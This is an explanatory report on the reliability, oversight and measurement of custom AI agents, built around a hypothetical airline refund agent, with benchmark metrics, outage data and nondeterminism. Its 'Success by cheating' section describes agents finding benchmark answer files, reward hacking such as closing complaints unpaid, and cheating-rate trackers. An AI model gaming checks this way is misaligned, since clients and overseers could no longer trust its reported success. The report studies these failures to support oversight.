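# Reliability and oversight of custom AI agents in client-facing software

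## Who builds, runs and depends on a custom agent

A custom AI agent is software, built for one company, in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as a refund system or a customer database. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can change a booking, pay out money or close a complaint. Many companies now use such agents to serve their customers without having trained the model or written the software around it. The agent's reliability (how consistently and predictably it behaves, and how bad its failures are) then depends on several organisations, each of which sees only part of the system.

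A hypothetical travel company uses an agent to answer questions about bookings and issue refunds. The agent handles 10,000 cases a month. A consultancy built it in ten weeks on a model that runs on another company's computers, then handed it over and left. The travel company's staff know the refund policy very well but hardly understand the software.

### From message to refund

Suppose a customer of this company writes in the chat window that the airline has cancelled their flight to Lisbon, gives the booking reference and asks for a refund.

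The message goes first to the scaffold, which is everything the consultancy put around the model: instructions, tools, data access, checks, and the control flow that determines what happens next. The scaffold combines the refund policy, the conversation so far, the new message and a list of tools into one long text. The list gives each tool's name, description and arguments. The scaffold sends the full text through the model API, the interface software uses to submit text to a model and receive its answer.

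The model returns more text, and no money has moved yet. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, the answer contains a block with the name of a tool and its arguments; the application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and returns the result. In the Lisbon case, the first answer names the booking lookup. The scaffold queries the database, finds a cancelled flight and a price of €240, adds both to the text and sends everything to the model again. The second answer names the refund tool, with €240 as the amount. The consultancy chose whether the scaffold compares that amount with the price paid before it calls the payment system. After the payment goes through, a third call to the model produces the sentence that the customer reads.

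An easy case therefore takes three model calls and two tool calls. If every case were this easy, the agent would make about 30,000 model calls a month. The model and the scaffold can fail independently. The model may give the wrong amount, or the scaffold may pay twice because the payment system was slow to respond. The payment may also fail while the customer still gets a friendly message confirming it.

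Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that an application's developers define and their own software executes. A refund tool is one of these functions, since it needs access to the travel company's payment system. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes an exception, a web search that runs on the company's infrastructure and returns its results in the same response.

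### What each party can see and change

Four parties are involved in this refund. The model provider trains the model and sells access to it. The builder, here the consultancy, makes the agent. The client, here the travel company, commissions the agent and offers it to the public. The end customer interacts with it. The table below shows the rough division among them in the travel company's case, though a contract can change some of the cells, especially those on logs and instructions.

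| | Model provider | Builder (until it leaves) | Client | End customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Holds and changes them | No access | No access | No access |
| Model version | Releases and retires versions | Picks one from those on offer | Can switch only through the scaffold's settings | No say, and usually no knowledge |
| Instructions | Receives them with each request | Writes them | Reads and edits them if the handover included them | Meets only their effects |
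| Tools | Receives descriptions, arguments and results | Writes and connects them | Runs the booking and payment systems behind them | Sees the money arrive, or not |
| Logs | Can analyse single requests | Decides what the scaffold records | Has payment and booking records, plus whatever the scaffold saves | Has the chat and a bank statement |
| Business rules | Sees them only as text in the instructions | Turns them into instructions and checks | Sets them | Can read the published terms |

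The provider holds the model's weights but has quite a narrow view of what an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, treating each call separately because Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests into one session of an agent's work. The researchers also could not tell whether an action really took place. When Claude ordered a financial trade, the trade might have been real or part of a test, and a person might have reviewed it later. In the Lisbon case, the provider could see a request for a €240 refund, but the travel company's records would show whether the money left the account and whether the customer was owed it.

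The client has the opposite problem. It can see every payment and knows the policy exactly, but it cannot see why the agent paid one customer and refused another. The consultancy that built the agent came closest to seeing both sides, at least during the ten weeks. It has since left, and no one now fills the builder's role in the table. The instructions and checks it wrote still run in every case, but no one who understands them is available to change them.

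### Why the client cannot audit the model

To audit the model itself, an auditor would want its weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output), or at least enough access to run one frozen version on as many inputs as necessary and record what happens inside it. Knowing the training data would help the auditor find where the model is likely to be weak. The auditor would also need a written standard for what counts as a wrong refund, and the people and computers to do the work.

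Even then, the weights contain no line of code that deals with cancelled flights, so the auditor would have to infer the model's behaviour from experiments. The findings would hold only for the version, instructions and tools tested, so an audit of the model alone would not establish how the travel company's agent behaves.

The client usually cannot begin, because the model's weights are closed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found closed-source models in 17 of the 20 agent projects studied closely. A provider that sells access to such a model has an obvious commercial reason not to hand over the weights, and a travel company has no leverage to make it do so.

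The builder's code is a separate obstacle because the builder owns it. A consultancy that reuses the same scaffold for many clients may treat it as a trade secret and deliver a running service without the source. The client then cannot check whether the scaffold compares the refund with the price paid, even though such a check would take only a few lines of code that any competent programmer could read. The client can negotiate for access to the source before it signs the contract.

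Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) states that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems "lack the in-house resources to build and run frontier deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, because it was announcing a business that sells this help, but the claim is plausible. A company that could not build its agent is also unlikely to employ people with the skill to audit it.

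Removing one of these obstacles leaves the other two. If the travel company moved to a model with downloadable weights, it would have a very large file that nobody on its staff could examine. If it won the right to read the scaffold, it would still need someone who could understand it. The company can still test the agent's behaviour from outside with its own cases, without anyone's permission.

### The market for built-to-order agents

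During 2026 the two best-known model providers began building custom agents for clients themselves. Alliances with consulting firms came first. In February OpenAI signed up Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini to help sell and install Frontier, its platform for building and supervising agents. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that BCG and McKinsey would mostly advise on where to use agents, while Accenture and Capgemini would connect them to the client's data and systems. OpenAI's own engineers would work alongside all four firms.

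On May 11 OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. The company places "forward deployed engineers" inside client organisations. An engagement starts with a diagnosis of where AI could be most useful. The engineers then design, build, test and deploy systems for a few chosen workflows, connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. When it announced the company, OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 such engineers. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that a second purchase, of a firm called Northslope, would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds.

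Anthropic had announced its own venture a week before OpenAI's, with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The venture serves mid-sized companies and took the name Ode with Anthropic in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) described it as a standalone company built on Fractional AI, an engineering firm acquired in May. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* that Ode has since bought a consultancy. On November 3, the investor Hg announced another builder in *New AI transformation company raises funding to advance AI adoption in Europe* (2026). Hg is funding the company, which will build on Claude for European companies, and Anthropic is taking a stake.

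Barron's, a financial magazine, estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 800 forward deployed engineers in mid-November, most of them hired within the past year, according to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Neither company publishes a count, so Barron's based the estimate on LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions. The plans for outside consultants are much larger. OpenAI wants 300,000 certified by the end of 2026, and Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 forward deployed engineers by the end of 2027.

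These figures count money and staff and don't measure how many agents talk to the public. Anthropic's sample of tool calls suggests more modest use, at least up to early 2026. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. The sample exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a coding agent makes many calls per job and a refund agent makes two or three.

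One effect of the acquisitions is that provider and builder can now belong to the same group. Virgin Atlantic, a real travel company, shows how this comes about. Its website has a Concierge that helps customers plan trips and answers questions about the airline's loyalty programme. Virgin Atlantic named OpenAI as the supplier of the technology and Tomoro as the partner that built it, so at launch the airline was dealing with two separate firms. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised OpenAI on the UK side of the Tomoro purchase, now refers to the deal as done. OpenAI owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it, which puts the Concierge's builder and its model provider under one roof. (Ode's position is looser, since Anthropic is one of several founding partners there.)

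When the model provider owns the firm that builds a client's agent, the two have less room to blame each other for a failure than separate firms would. The builder's engineers may also hear earlier about changes to the model. But the builder has little reason to tell the client that a competitor's model would handle refunds better, as an independent builder could. The client, which can't judge the model itself, loses an adviser with no stake in the choice.

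### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

The best evidence on how companies build agents is a study by Pan and colleagues, who are mostly from universities. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilot use, and ran an online survey. They kept only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, out of 306 valid ones.

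The agents were simple and closely supervised. Fourteen of the 20 teams (70%) used an off-the-shelf model with written instructions and no further training. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. For evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the outputs, and 52% used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The main users were the company's own employees in 52% of cases and external customers in 40%.

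Each of these percentages is based on fewer than 86 answers, because every survey question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, 67 answered the one about users, and 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even in a random sample, 74% of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Respondents could also select several evaluation methods, so the 74% includes anyone who used human checking, even if it wasn't their main method. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes these teams as depending on it "primarily".

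The sample was not random, because the researchers started with teams in their own professional network and worked outwards. The interviewed teams were concentrated in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and companies that didn't want to talk about their agents did not take part. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A more important gap for this report is that the survey went to people who build agents, so the clients who live with the results are largely missing. The models have also improved a great deal since November 2025, and the limits on steps may have loosened as well.

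The interviews are probably more useful than the percentages because they include the builders' reasons. Teams limited their agents' autonomy because they could not otherwise make them reliable enough. Many released an agent internally first, where mistakes did less harm and an expert was nearby. Teams that served outside customers restricted their agents further by fixing the sequence of actions, limiting retrieval to chosen documents, and requiring a person's approval at critical steps.

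The travel company's agent is among the 40% that serve external customers, and a refund is surely a critical step. If the company followed the practice these builders described, a person would approve each refund. If every case ended in a refund and each approval took three minutes, this would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. That is a large part of the work the company bought the agent to save.

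## How agent reliability is measured

The travel company will want to know which refunds its agent can pay without a person's approval. It can't determine this from the average success rate the consultancy will probably offer, say 90%, because two agents with the same average can fail in very different ways.

### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose the company's cases fall into ten equally common kinds. Agent A always solves nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, which is return tickets with one leg already flown. Agent B solves nine in ten cases of every kind and fails at random on the rest. Each agent would mishandle about 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly cases.

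Running every task several times shows the difference between the two agents. Pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k attempts, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one. With five attempts, the two agents score as follows.

| | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent B | 90% | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999 |

A high pass@k is useful when someone can identify a successful attempt, as a programmer can by running tests on five versions of a program. But a refund agent gets only one attempt per case, and money refunded by mistake may not be recoverable.

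Agent A is much easier to manage because the company can keep part-used tickets away from it. Agent B's errors aren't limited to a particular kind of case, so the company can't avoid them this way. Persistent customers can also exploit B. It correctly refuses an ineligible refund request nine times in ten, but a customer who tries in five separate chats has a 41% chance of getting a refund at least once.

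Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites early results in which agents solved 60% of tasks on a single run but only 25% consistently over repeated runs. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, ran 18 models five times each on routine business tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a pass^5 of 52%.

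GPT-5.5's score rose only to about 60% on the most generous scoring. It seems to have solved roughly half of the tasks every time and failed about 40% of them under any scoring, which is closer to agent A than to agent B. I think Toloka's comparison of this result to a coin flip gives the wrong picture, because an agent that flipped a coin on every run would have a pass^5 of about 3%.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

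Success on a whole task also depends on how many steps it takes. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At the same rate per step, the Lisbon refund, with its three model calls and two tool calls, would succeed 95% of the time, which means about 490 failed cases a month. For a 20-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to succeed 99.95% of the time.

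This multiplication assumes that steps fail independently and that no error is repaired, and often neither is true. A model that misreads the refund policy at the start will probably get several steps wrong in the same case. The failures are then concentrated in fewer cases, so more cases finish without an error than the formula predicts. If all 20 steps succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 99% of the time. A later step can also repair an earlier one, for example when a booking lookup finds nothing and the agent asks the customer for the reference again. But late steps may be harder than early ones, and then a 99% rate measured on short tasks is too optimistic for long ones.

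Assuming independence is more dangerous when a second model checks the first. Say the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 10% wrong, and the checker misses 10% of errors in general. If their errors were independent, 1% of refunds, or 100 a month, would be wrong and go uncaught. But a checker that runs on the same model may accept the misreading that caused the error. If it misses 60% of the agent's errors, 600 wrong refunds get through each month. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which the failures of agents on the same model were so strongly correlated that multiplying their separate reliabilities was invalid.

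### Four dimensions of reliability

The most detailed attempt to measure agent reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), by six researchers at Princeton University. They start from the definition used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because the field has no agreed notion of failure, no fixed mix of tasks and no fixed operating conditions. (A refund agent comes closer than most to meeting these requirements, since the company can count its cases and has a written policy.) The researchers instead propose twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each is scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

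An agent is consistent if it does the same thing when it meets the same task again. For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and take the share of successes, p. They then average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

If the agent approves a valid refund in three of five identical runs, p is 0.6 and the task scores 0.04. Four successes in five give 0.36, and five give 1. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64 over many runs. Using only a few runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time at random still gets an average score of 0.2 over five runs.

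The February 2026 preprint used a faulty version of this formula that scored every task with a mixed record as zero, so its outcome-consistency figures are too low. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, according to the team's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Other consistency measures compare the actions an agent takes, their order and their cost across runs. These matter to a client that has to audit the agent's work or pay for its model calls.

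Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change. Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without technical failures:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, capped at 1

If the refund agent normally solves 80% of cases but solves 72% when its tools sometimes time out, it scores 0.90 (72% divided by 80%). The researchers use the same ratio for reworded requests and for changes in data format, such as when a booking system starts writing dates differently.

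The predictability measures use a confidence score from 0 to 100 that the agent gives after it finishes a task. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. To calculate it, one sorts the cases into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of cases:

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of cases × |success rate − average confidence|)

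In a hypothetical set of 100 refunds, an agent gives 95% confidence on 60 and gets 54 of them (90%) right. It gives 70% confidence on the other 40 and gets 20 (50%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.20. Weighted by each group's share of the refunds, they add up to 0.11, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

An agent can have perfect calibration and still give no warning about individual cases. If it succeeds on three quarters of its cases and reports 75% confidence on every one, the average is exactly right, but the scores can't help anyone decide which cases a person should see. Discrimination measures this separately:

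discrimination = share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence

If an agent's confidence scores are 95, 90 and 60 on its successes and 80 and 50 on its failures, there are six pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in five of them, so discrimination is 0.83. Confidence scores unrelated to the results give about 0.5. The researchers sum up predictability with the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared error of the confidence scores.

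The safety measures concern broken rules. Compliance is the share of cases without a violation. Harm severity takes only the cases with one and gives the worst violation in each a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high):

harm severity score = 1 − average weight of the worst violation

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in four of 100 cases, and two of the violations are low severity, one is medium and one is high. Their average weight is 0.5, so the harm score is 0.5. The combined safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.98. Eight low-severity violations or two high-severity ones would also give 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because averaging would hide rare but serious failures.

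### The Princeton experiment

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA are meant for a general assistant and can require browsing the web, reading files and running code. Tau-bench (τ-bench) is much closer to the travel company's business. A simulated customer asks an airline agent to book, change, cancel or refund something. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

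Only 26 of the 50 airline tasks were usable, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the airline tasks lists the kinds of error. In some tasks, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Others referred to dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

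According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero for models that allowed it. Results still varied, partly because of rounding in the computer arithmetic and changing loads on the provider's servers. A client therefore can't make an agent perfectly repeatable just by setting its temperature to zero.

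For the robustness tests, the researchers had the older model GPT-4o reword each request five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults and server errors 25%, and the rest were rate limits, network failures and damaged responses. GPT-4o also judged whether agents had broken rules, and the researchers acknowledge that this judge has reliability problems.

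The fault test was milder than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so a lasting fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. A call that ends in a fault never runs, so the experiment leaves out the fault that should worry a refund company most, in which the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost and the agent pays again.

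### What the researchers found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, has an overall reliability score of 0.69 and an accuracy of 16.7%. The best model on Princeton's dashboard has an overall reliability score of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%.

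I would be careful about comparing those two trends. A bad agent scores near zero on accuracy but much higher on reliability, partly because an agent that always fails counts as consistent. How far reliability "lags" behind accuracy therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers built the reliability score, and the individual measures are more informative.

Outcome consistency was modest for all models. Agents mostly chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to approach a task. Almost all models did well under injected faults, as expected from such a mild test. They coped less well with rewording, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that tau-bench's small set of valid actions limits the damage from a misunderstanding, whereas on GAIA a slightly different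 reading can lead to an entirely different web search. This is encouraging for the travel company, whose agent can also take only a few actions.

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still badly overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination generally rose on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models got worse. If agents declined the tau-bench tasks they were least confident about, most models would do no better than if they declined tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to choose the right tasks to decline.

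The newest models broke rules much less often. The most common violation across all models was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect charge or a refund larger than the price paid. This is the central risk for a refund agent, and ordinary software can partly check for it by comparing the refund with the price paid.

### Whether better models make reliability work unnecessary

A natural objection is that better models will soon make this extra measurement pointless. A model that solves every task is consistent by definition, and it can accurately report full confidence every time. On this view, a client should wait for better models instead of paying for reliability tests.

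Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two models with equal accuracy below 100% can differ as agents A and B do. They add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so perfect scores are likely to remain out of reach. This last point is weak for the travel company, because harder benchmarks won't make its refunds harder to handle.

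The dashboard allows a more direct test, with separate pages for *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but the figures on these pages are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three runs of 26 tasks), whereas no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five runs of 26 tasks) rounds to 79.5%. With three runs per task, one can calculate how many tasks each model solved every time.

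| 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs with a rule violation | 50 of 78 | 4 of 78 | 5 of 78 |

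These results seem to support the objection more than the paper's headline suggests. Outcome consistency barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and the whole change came from one task. But pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, rose from about half to about 70%, closely following accuracy. This figure matters more to a client that wants valid refunds paid every time. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect the gain because a task that goes from always failing to always succeeding scores 1 both before and after.

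Higher accuracy can also account for most of the improvement in calibration. An agent that always claimed complete certainty would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy. That score would be 0.603 for GPT-5.2 and 0.795 for GPT-5.5, a rise of 0.19, and their actual scores rose by 0.16. The newer model may have been right more often while remaining about as overconfident as before. The rise in discrimination does suggest that its confidence scores became more useful, although this is based on only 16 failed runs.

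GPT-5.5 solved 15 more runs than GPT-5.2 but broke a rule in five runs, compared with four for GPT-5.2. A one-run difference is noise, and the judge is imperfect, so it is safest to assume that the violation rate did not change. Based on the harm scores, each model committed at least one high-severity violation. If the refund agent's cases resembled these tasks, it would commit about 640 violations a month at GPT-5.5's rate.

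On GAIA, the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in consistency is wider. GPT-5.5 almost doubled GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 33.2% to 62.8%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA. The objection is therefore partly right. Better models solve more tasks every time, but some tasks still have unpredictable results, and the rule violations remain.

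None of these results cover the strongest current models. In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page has more recent results on airline tasks from a successor to tau-bench. The best score there on November 20 was 80.0%, by GPT-5.1. This is poor evidence about what the best models can do, because GPT-5.1 is an older model and OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that serve each model. GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 may well do much better on all of these measures, and a client that plans to use one should run the repeated tests on it.

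The reliability an agent needs depends on whether anyone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output. If nobody reviews the output, the agent's mistakes reach the customer directly.

### Success by cheating

A success rate can also be too high because the agent found a way around the task. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA setup, they found that agents could reach a file containing the correct answers. They also found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The team closed these routes before publishing the final results.

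AI researchers use the term reward hacking for passing a check without doing the task behind it. A refund agent that the company grades on closed cases could mark a complaint as resolved without paying the customer. Tau-bench would catch this because the refund would be missing from the database. If the agent skipped the identity check but paid the right person, Tau-bench would miss the error because the database would be correct, and only the separate compliance measure would cover it.

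Gray Swan, an AI security startup, has launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks of agent behaviour, including one for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). These differences are far larger than a client would guess from the models' general abilities.

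Gray Swan argues that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". The total depends on how often such chances arise. If one arose in every ten refund cases, the travel company could expect about 8 instances of cheating a month at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, 41 at Claude Fable 5.2's and 628 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that this is the best result, with the next model at 39%. On Gray Swan's test, however, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. A client can't assume either percentage applies to its own agent, though both tests found high rates for Grok and Gemini models.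 Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit the cheating, and a builder can add one with almost no effort.

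## Depending on a model that someone else runs and changes

A test result describes an agent on the day of the test. The travel company's agent may behave differently a month later even if nobody has changed the scaffold, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider's engineers keep changing how it runs. Some failures on the provider's side stop the agent completely, and the company notices within minutes, while others make the answers slightly worse for weeks.

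### Outages

Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that the Claude API had 99.46% uptime over the 90 days to August 26, which means almost 12 hours of downtime. For the 90 days to June 10, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17%, or about 18 hours of downtime. A single client may do better or worse than such averages. OpenAI's figures, for example, combine all customers, models and types of error, according to *Increased error rates* (OpenAI, 2026).

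A refund depends on the booking database and the payment system as well as the model. If each of the three services is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available 98.5% of the time (0.995³). The agent is then unavailable for about 11 hours in a 30-day month, and about 150 of the 10,000 cases arrive while at least one service is down.

An agent may depend on more outside services than the client knows. On November 12 and 13, Claude's tools for Microsoft 365 mail and calendars returned errors for about 24 hours, and Anthropic (2026) traced the problem to an incident at Microsoft. An agent that read customers' emails through those tools would have stopped working even though the model was fine.

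Adding a second model provider removes only part of the downtime. If two model APIs are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about one minute a month (0.005² of the time), but the booking and payment systems fail as often as before.

| Setup | Availability | Downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| One service at 99.5% | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Model API, booking database and payment system | 98.5% | 10.7 hours |
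| The same with a second, independent model API | 99.0% | 7.2 hours |
| The same, if a tenth of each model API's downtime overlaps with the other's | 99.0% | 7.5 hours |

Models from different companies can fail at the same time. On September 3, 2026, Claude and SpaceXAI's model Grok began failing around 6:30 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex followed at about 7:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude recovered by 9:16 and Grok at about 10. SpaceXAI blamed its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said whether Claude's errors came from there.

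ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that some users suspected an influx of people locked out of Claude and Grok had caused OpenAI's outage. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. Cursor, a coding tool, also had problems that morning even though it offers models from more than one company. It attributed the problems to Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

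If the travel company had used Claude with Grok as its backup, it would have had no working agent for most of that morning. OpenAI's API might have worked better, since these reports list ChatGPT and Codex among the failures but not the API.

### Why a fallback model needs its own tests

A backup model is useful only if the agent works on it. The consultancy wrote the instructions and checks while watching how one model responded to them. Another model may also refund the booking fee when told to "refund the fare", or format a tool's arguments in a way that the scaffold rejects. Since the backup runs for only a few hours a month, such faults can go unnoticed until the main model fails.

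Suppose the agent gets 90% of cases right on its usual model and 70% on an untested fallback, and that about 50 cases arrive during the 3.6 hours a month when the usual model is down. The fallback would get about 15 of them wrong, compared with about 5 for the usual model. Some of the extra errors would be payments that the company can't recover.

Waiting for the model to come back is often better. Pan and colleagues found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 15 of the 20 agent projects they studied could work asynchronously, meaning that nobody needed an immediate answer. A refund can usually wait a few hours too. The scaffold could save the request, tell the customer that an answer will come later, and process it when the model is back. This requires no second provider and also works when the booking or payment system fails. A customer stranded at an airport can't wait, so the message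 should also give a phone number.

### Rate limits, slow answers and suspended accounts

A model API can also refuse the travel company's requests while it works normally for everyone else. Providers limit how many requests and how much text an account may send per minute. The agent normally makes about 42 model calls an hour. If a storm grounds flights and 2,000 passengers write within one hour, it needs 6,000 calls, or 100 a minute, and may hit a limit that nobody had noticed. The scaffold should then wait longer after each refusal before retrying, because hundreds of chats retrying at once will exceed the limit again. The company can ask the provider for its limit in advance and simulate such a day.

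Slow answers are harder to spot, since the service is still up. A refund takes three model calls in a row, so a delay of 20 seconds per call keeps the customer waiting for a minute. The scaffold has to time out at some point, and if it does so on the third call, the payment has already gone through but the customer gets no confirmation and may well ask for the refund again.

A provider can also suspend an account, as contracts usually allow, and it can do so by mistake. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits, and its API refused their requests, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History*, which collects notices from status pages. If the consultancy still holds the account it opened, the travel company can't appeal a suspension, because it isn't the provider's customer.

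### Different answers to the same question

An agent can answer identical requests differently even when the provider has changed nothing. The Princeton researchers saw this at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same input should produce the same output.

Rounding is part of the reason it doesn't. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

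Because computers round numbers as they add them, the order of the additions can slightly change a model's calculations. That order can vary because a server processes several customers' requests together to save time, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up the additions. A customer's refund decision can therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the common explanation that the variation arises because the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, since the calculations behind a model's answers give identical results when repeated on an identical batch.

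Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally probable, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one the model produced. The responses then diverged further because each new token depends on the ones before it.

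The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate test on a smaller model, the rewrite slowed the job from 26 seconds to 42. The travel company can't make this change itself, since the software runs on the provider's servers.

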